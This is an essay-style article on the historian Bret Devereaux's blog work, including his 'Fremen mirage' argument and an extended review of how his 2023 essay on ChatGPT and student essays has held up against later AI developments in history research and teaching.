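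But farmers also had more children and could feed more soldiers, so their success is good evidence that richer societies win wars but weaker evidence that each of their soldiers was better. Devereaux's research on Rome helps in judging individual soldiers because it concerns what each man carried. But Rome's small revenues might make it look like the hardy, poor society of the theory. Devereaux would have to answer that Rome's wealth lay in its farming households.

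The Mongols, who conquered China and much of the Islamic world from the steppe, are the obvious counterexample. In the Gondor series Devereaux noted that Mongol cavalry could cover 60 miles a day, and put this down to the advantages of being nomads. On that view they won because they grew up using horses, not because they were poor. This is consistent with his argument against hardship as a cause, but it also means that some less settled societies did produce better soldiers for certain kinds of war.

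The meme also claims that a single society weakens as its people grow comfortable, which comparing farmers with nomads does not test. Rome between 264 and 146 BCE is a better test, and it counts against the meme, because Rome grew much richer in those years and kept winning its wars.

Some readers argued about whether *Dune* itself fits the pattern. In *The Fremen Mirage, Interlude*, Devereaux (2020) based his answer only on how Herbert's text presents the Fremen, not on what readers might imagine about them. In May 2020 he made the wider argument in a Foreign Policy article, "Hard Times Don't Make Strong Soldiers".

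### Armies and their societies

In the summer of 2026 Devereaux published "Pre-Modern Armies for Worldbuilders", an eight-post series that gives people who invent fictional worlds rules for designing armies. The rules are based on how historical armies recruited, equipped, paid and led their men. The main principle is that armies "cannot help but recreate their civilian social structures on the battlefield". Commanders, for example, come from the people who already dominate civilian life. The last posts check some fictional armies against the rules.

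The principle fits his earlier accounts of Rome's self-equipped farmers and Carthage's mixed armies, but "cannot help but" is probably too strong. The rulers of medieval Egypt bought enslaved boys from abroad and trained them as cavalry, called Mamluks, so that their army would have no ties to local society. The Mamluks later took over the state. Navies also complicate the principle. After repeated questions from readers, he wrote a separate post in August on how pre-modern states paid for them.

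Devereaux also writes about present-day wars and politics. His CV lists nine articles for Foreign Policy between May 2020 and March 2024, among them "The U.S. Military Needs Citizen-Soldiers, Not Warriors" and "What Makes Armies Commit Atrocities?" In March 2026 he published a long post on the blog about the war in Iran, and later that year he published an introduction to military theory there, which argued that the world economy depends on the United States Navy.

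### Readers and the case for public history

The Sparta series had about 415,000 page views by August 2022, second only to the Gondor series. In his retrospective, Devereaux warned that Google's stricter count would be 10 to 15 percent lower. If every reader had read all seven parts, the total would represent between 50,000 and 60,000 people.

Income from supporters on Patreon is a better measure of how many readers care enough to pay, or of how much they pay.

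| Year | Patreon income |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $9,867 |
| 2021 | $30,038 |
| 2022 | $53,311 |
| 2023 | $81,249 |
| 2024, to autumn | $67,963 |

The total rose more than eightfold in three years. In 2023 it was nearly six times what an adjunct would earn teaching four courses at the average rate he quotes. Growth seems to have slowed after that, since the 2024 total was on track to be only somewhat higher than 2023's.

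Devereaux has said that all of his audience comes by word of mouth. The Gondor series spread this way within months. A member of the discussion site MetaFilter posted links to it, and in MetaFilter's *'So passes Denethor, son of Ecthelion,' said Gandalf* (2019) another reader reported having already moved on to his posts about ancient polytheism. The link blog kottke.org also recommended it, in *A Military Historian's Look at the Siege of Gondor*. He credits the Sparta series' success to its being free, easy to link to and long enough to set out the evidence, as well as to his choice of familiar films, which he had mentioned in the alumni profile. Scholars had already written short essays against Sparta's admirers, but a short essay must rely on its writer's authority, which those admirers may not accept.

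He thinks historians have to do this work because bad history passes from one generation to the next through teaching. Undergraduates read Plutarch's flattering life of the Spartan lawgiver Lycurgus with little help in questioning it. Some become schoolteachers and pass on what they remember, which novelists and film-makers then repeat. A correction in an academic journal reaches almost none of these people. In March 2024 he made a larger claim in Foreign Policy, under the headline "The History Crisis is a National Security Problem".

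He also argues that historians may defend a fringe position to colleagues, who can judge it, but should give the public only views that a good number of experts still find defensible. They should also tell readers when expert views vary widely. His example is the population of Roman Italy. He favours a low estimate, but would not object to a textbook that used a middle one. By his own account, the Sparta series met the first requirement. It did less well on the second, because readers did not learn how far specialists disagreed until the retrospective three years later.

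## His 2023 essay on ChatGPT: argument, readers and later evidence

In February 2023 Devereaux wrote on Twitter that students had already handed him assignments written by ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released in late 2022. People replying argued about whether the program had made the college essay obsolete, and on 17 February he responded on his blog, ACOUP, with a long essay called "On ChatGPT". It discusses what the program could do and why teachers assign essays, but not whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

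Devereaux was writing outside his field and limited his claims accordingly. He declined to predict what machine learning might do later and assessed ChatGPT only "in its current form", as a user judging whether it met his needs. He worked from answers he had requested himself, because privacy law kept him from discussing his students' papers. Most of the essay therefore describes one product in one month, though some of it applies more broadly.

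### The argument

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more. As Devereaux explains it, training records how words occur in relation to one another, and human trainers then refine the results by writing sample answers and ranking the program's attempts. He compared ChatGPT to a reader who read every book in a library once, kept only the statistical relations between the words, and burned the library. It can answer that the First World War started in 1914 because those words often appear together. But it has no separate fact to check the answer against, so its false answers sound just as confident.

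He disliked calling these inventions "hallucinations" because a program that makes up a plausible book title is working as designed. He also considered the objection that a web of associations is itself a kind of knowledge. He answered that people judge how reliable their associations are and check them against the things the words refer to. For example, the words "wool blanket" remind them of how real blankets feel.

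Devereaux defined an essay as an argument for a truth about something outside the essay itself. The writer observes a subject, reaches a conclusion, puts the evidence in order and then communicates the result. He thought ChatGPT was incapable of observing or analysing and incompetent at ordering evidence, which left only the communication. He argued that readers want the thought inside an essay, and compared the program to a kindly neighbour who sees how much you enjoy your parcels and orders you empty boxes.

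This objection matters less in a classroom, where nobody needs the essay to be original. Devereaux sets essays partly to make students think about a question, such as whether Alexander deserves to be called "great", and partly to teach them forms such as the newspaper op-ed. But his main reason is to have them practise coming up with an idea, supporting it and communicating it. Students who hand in ChatGPT's text miss that practice. He compared the exercise to having beginners forge nails. The teacher expects bad nails and has no use for them, but the beginners learn by making them and hearing what is wrong with each.

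Devereaux compared AI development to alchemy in reply to people who told him that later versions would overcome every fault. Alchemists tried to turn lead into gold through chemical reactions. They discovered a good deal of chemistry, but they could not have succeeded, because turning lead into gold means removing three protons from each atom, which no chemical reaction can do. They knew gold's outward qualities but not what made it gold. Devereaux thought that AI developers were likewise imitating the outward behaviour of a mind without knowing what a mind is. He accepted that the imitation might eventually become a mind, but warned that it might also be a dead end.

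### Two tests on Roman history

Devereaux asked ChatGPT how Edward Luttwak's *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* relates to Benjamin Isaac's *The Limits of Empire*. Isaac wrote his book to rebut Luttwak's, and argued that the Romans did not think of strategy in that way at all. ChatGPT's answer described each book and concluded that they "intersect in some ways". Devereaux found the right answer in the first paragraph of a 1990 review, which was the first free result of a Google search. When he asked ChatGPT for Isaac's main critics, the list it gave had four scholars who had reviewed the book but not Everett Wheeler, whose critique Devereaux considers the most influential.

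He concluded that the program could not understand information it had been trained on, but his test doesn't quite show that. He was fairly sure, but not certain, that the training text included the review. Even if it did, the program might have failed to recall the review but been able to use it correctly if given the text. Asking one version one question is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

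For the other test he chose the subject of his own research, the causes of Roman military success in the third and second centuries BCE, and asked for 8,000 words to see how the program would organise a long piece. By his count, the essay contained 38 factual claims, of which 7 were right, 7 badly distorted the facts and 24 were false. He acknowledged that others might count differently, but the essay would have failed his course by a wide margin.

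A commenter on Devereaux's essay noticed that ChatGPT's text was almost entirely about the Romans, a fault not included in the count. Explaining why the Romans won also means explaining why their enemies' strengths did not save them, and Devereaux's own research depends on that comparison. Another reader asked ChatGPT about Spartan defeats and got an answer in which Athens beat Sparta in 404 BCE, the year Sparta won the Peloponnesian War.

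### How the essay reached readers

ACOUP already had a large audience, and the essay drew 369 comments. Readers were still commenting in late May 2023, when one linked to a news report about a lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Several of the best comments under Devereaux's post were about his comparison with alchemy. One reader objected that gold has an exact definition and "mind" does not, so a machine with all the properties people associate with minds might simply be one. Another complained that he had dismissed functionalism without discussing it. Functionalism, a mainstream view in philosophy, holds that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. A defender replied that Devereaux had said only that the simple word associations in ChatGPT lack understanding. The response to this, which has held up well, was that the most efficient way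 to predict the next word in many different texts may be to form a working model of the things they describe. One commenter pointed out that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had based a famous critique of early AI research on the same comparison.

Other readers doubted his account of university teaching. Two recalled degrees in which, they said, students got good marks for stringing together words loosely related to the topic, so a chatbot would have been good enough. Another asked why students should not use ChatGPT openly and attach the prompt and the output.

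Vice interviewed Devereaux and quoted the essay in *ChatGPT Is So Bad at Essays That Professors Can Spot It Instantly*. He said reading ChatGPT's prose was like having a restaurant's whole menu put through a blender and served as soup. *ChatGPT Is Impressive for a Bot, But Not for a Human* (2023), published on another ancient-history blog two days after his essay, reached similar conclusions, but the resemblance does not show that he influenced it. There is no good evidence that Devereaux's essay shaped syllabuses or university policies, though it clearly reached readers willing to argue with it.

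### What has changed since 2023

Invented sources were the easiest fault to catch, since a marker only had to check whether they existed. By 2025 that check had become much less useful. In *Generative AI and History in 2025*, Blevins (2025) describes testing ChatGPT's "Deep Research" feature, which searches the web before it writes a report. He asked it for an essay on scholarship about the American state in the West, his own speciality. It returned 7,000 words in six minutes, with no glaring mistakes and no fabricated citations. He thought the essay was better in some respects than any of the kind he wrote as a doctoral student. Its main weakness was citing scholarship at third or fourth hand, because Deep Research could not get past paywalls.

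The burned library is also out of date as a description of how people use these programs. Models can now search the web, read documents that the user supplies and run code. In *How Do We Talk about LLMs?* (2026), Clifford, a historian of urban Britain, tested the difference this makes with Anthropic's Claude Fable. He asked it why the Labour Group won the 1898 election in West Ham, on the edge of London. His own book argues that a drought and the resulting water shortage were a large part of the reason. Without the book, the model gave the standard account and guessed at flooding as a cause. When he supplied the book, it summarised his argument in minutes and raised an objection that no reviewer had made. The objection was that candidates who wanted public control of gas and water had won the London County Council election five months before the shortage began, so West Ham may have been following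 a wider trend.

Devereaux's question about Luttwak and Isaac lacked this comparison. Working from memory, the model failed much as ChatGPT had in 2023, producing fluent generalities but leaving out the argument. It could analyse the argument when the text was available, so at least part of the earlier failure was probably due to poor recall.

Clifford also gave six models a question that assumed increasing violence on cotton plantations had helped to modernise the American economy. Most of the answers, including one from Google's Gemini Pro 3.1, presented the historian Edward Baptist's thesis as settled fact. Fable's answer first questioned the premise, then described Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode's challenge to Baptist. ChatGPT's answer in 2023 had missed this kind of relationship between books. Only the newest and most expensive systems were likely to get such relationships right, and Clifford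 notes that most historians have never used them.

Chatbots also still make errors. DeLong (2026), in *Please*, describes one that listed a non-existent second volume of a fantasy series and, a week later, gave a largely imaginary account of Europe during the Second World War. *The Parable of Flotillus* (2025), in which a classicist deliberately led ChatGPT to invent an ancient figure, warns that such programs also fabricate unprompted during literature searches. NACBS, an association of historians of Britain, published an exchange in which Gemini credited the historian Brian Lewis with confirming the wording of a secret society's motto, but Lewis's work contains no such wording. Such mistakes are harder to catch than an invented book because the scholar and the research are real.

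Devereaux was too confident about detection. He expected attentive markers to recognise machine-written essays quickly and detection software to improve. Even in 2023, as Vice pointed out, professors knew only about the essays they had caught, and better ones might have passed unnoticed. A teacher writing for the Wabash Center, which supports teachers of religion, concluded after two years that neither people nor programs can reliably detect AI use unless it is blatant and unskilled.

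In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a more favourable report, a professor found a commercial detector effective but could not tell whether enforcement had stopped the cheating or taught students to hide it. Unusually many students dropped the courses in the first week, and the professor's teaching evaluations were the lowest since 2019. Detectors also examine only text. According to *AI Detection and Accountability*, a university guide, AI agents in a web browser can now complete coursework inside a university's teaching software.

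Devereaux foresaw that adjuncts and teaching assistants with too many papers would struggle most, because they would not have time to read them closely. These teachers probably also have a reason to ignore suspected ChatGPT use, since poor evaluations could hurt their chances of having their contracts renewed.

His advice on assignments has also dated. He wrote that if ChatGPT could produce a decent essay for a history class, the assignment was probably badly designed. AI can now produce a decent survey of scholarship, which every doctoral student in history has to write, so by his standard that assignment is probably badly designed too. He also thought ChatGPT could not analyse a primary source unless many people had already done so. Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, gives his students a paragraph from a Japanese schoolgirl's wartime diary, which he translated from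 a privately printed edition that is not online. Commentary on the diary is unlikely to be in any model's training data, but a student can still paste in the paragraph and ask a model to comment on it.

### Whether it took a different machine

Devereaux wrote in February 2023 that original thought seemed to need "a completely different program", one that could observe the world, analyse facts about it and reach conclusions. In his view, gradually improving ChatGPT would no more produce such a program than improving a can-opener would produce a mobile phone. He suspected that such a machine was possible, but did not think anyone could take that for granted.

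The clearest evidence against him comes from mathematics. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, lists several famous problems that language models solved in the autumn of 2026, when they began to solve hard problems by the hundred. They include the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, has verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although human experts do not yet understand it. Nobody had written these proofs before, so remixing existing essays does not describe well how the models produced them.

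Historians have nothing like Lean, so Humphries looked for an obscure question with a definite answer that nobody had put online. He chose an anonymous sketchbook at Yale that includes a drawing of Fort St. Joseph on Lake Huron. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026), OpenAI's model named Chabot as the probable artist and found a reference to a 162-page diary, which supplied evidence for the identification. Humphries reported in a follow-up, *The Implications of Fast History* (2026), that two Canadian museum researchers, Abe Zettek and Shawn Patterson, had identified the same man two years earlier but had not published it. The discovery was not new, but this makes the test stronger, because people had reached the same answer independently and the model could not have copied it from a website.

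Some historians told Humphries that the case was untypical of their work, and he replied that a professional had spent years on the same problem. Both points are fair, since naming an artist is a historian's job but has one right answer, which a diary can confirm. Explaining why Rome won its wars means weighing causes that nobody can measure separately, and no document will settle the matter. Clifford sees a further limit in the choice of questions. A model will discuss Chinese power in the past if asked, but it has not lived through China's recent rise and has no reason of its own to raise the subject.

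Other historians still held a view close to Devereaux's in late 2025. Heppler (2025), in *Generative AI and the Work of History*, argued that AI cannot generate new knowledge or tell historians that their question is wrong. The mathematical proofs contradict the first claim, and Fable's answer about cotton contradicts the second. However, most of the models Clifford tried would have supported the second claim.

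Blevins explains that "reasoning" models break a problem into smaller steps and use more computing power on it, while agents plan a task and adjust the plan as they go. With access to documents and the web, such systems do much of what Devereaux wanted from a new machine, if reading sources counts as observing. He could fairly reply that they are no longer the program he tested, but they are still large language models, which developers built by improving the old kind and adding to it. If every sufficiently better model counted as a new machine, his claim that one was needed could never be proved wrong. On the more natural reading, he was wrong that improving the old kind would not produce these abilities, though probably right that predicting words from memory would not be enough.

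The proofs show that Devereaux was wrong to conclude that a program of this kind could have nothing original to deliver. They do not settle whether a model understands anything, which he also denied, because a functionalist and an opponent of functionalism can agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about whether the model understands it.

### What teaching essays are for

The argument about practice applies even if ChatGPT writes good essays, because a student learns as little from handing in a machine's excellent essay as from handing in its poor one. Although Blevins and Heppler disagree about how much AI can do for historians, both call it toxic for education.

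Heppler gives his own training as an example. He had expected to write his dissertation on the American Indian Movement until a professor assigned him an essay on scholarship about new economies in the American West. The reading drew his interest to Silicon Valley, and he later wrote a book about it. When he asked Claude for a similar essay, it produced a reasonable one in about eight minutes, but he would have learned very little from starting with it. One historian's recollection is weak evidence about students in general, though it shows clearly what a student can lose by taking a shortcut. Herzog (2026), in *The text is not the product*, likewise argues that AI forces academics to rethink the assumption that they and their students are there to produce texts.

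The nail comparison is less useful for explaining why the practice is worth having, since factories took over nail-making and few people now learn to forge nails. Devereaux's answer relied partly on the machine's limits. He wrote in a footnote that a calculator can do basic arithmetic for you but ChatGPT cannot think for you, an argument that is now much less convincing. He also argued that most graduates will have to notice something, draw a conclusion and defend it to a boss or a customer, often aloud, and this argument holds up better. Graduates will also need to judge a model's output. Lewis, for example, could correct Gemini only because he knew the archive.

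It is harder to work out how to make students practise than it was in 2023. The American Historical Association (2025) reported that 68.9 percent of 148 members who answered a survey in mid-2024 had redesigned courses to avoid or limit misuse of AI. Clifford replaced the research essay in his course with an online map project, then found that an AI agent could build the whole map. He has since rebuilt the course again and still worries about what students lose when they don't write a traditional essay.

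A historian argues in *The AI Nuisance*, an article from the American Association of University Professors, that teachers can keep largely the same methods and goals with a few adjustments. In *AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder*, Breen (2025) quotes a writer who calls it "madness" to ban AI tools and carry on as before, and agrees that AI is already transforming the humanities. Some historians have brought AI into their courses, including John Lewis Gaddis, a leading historian of the Cold War, who uses it in teaching and research and whom Adamantidi (2026) interviewed for *AI and the Historian*.

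Devereaux's simplest remedy, the essay written in class, still works against most cheating. It tests whether students can argue from what they know, but not whether they can do weeks of research, the kind of observation he put first among an essayist's tasks.

### The closing appeal and his later remarks

Devereaux ended by asking inventors to weigh the consequences of a machine before they release it. He named sarin gas as an invention that nobody should use, and rejected the excuse that someone else would build the thing anyway. These remarks were about technology in general. He raised more modest questions about ChatGPT itself, including whether it would just fill the internet with junk.

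It has gone some way towards that for history. Blevins found a YouTube channel with 182,000 subscribers that had posted 286 AI-generated history videos of two to three hours each in seven months. Devereaux has spent years trying to reach the same public with long, carefully argued posts.

Devereaux does not seem to have written a second essay on AI or announced a change of view, though he may have said more on social media. In November 2026 "On ChatGPT" was still the only post on his blog tagged "Pedagogy". He mentioned AI in passing in *Fireside Friday, July 10, 2026 (On the Chud Vision of Roman History)* (Devereaux, 2026), a post about far-right enthusiasts for the ancient and medieval past. He complained that admirers of the crusades share "vague AI images" of crusaders and never study the details of an actual siege.
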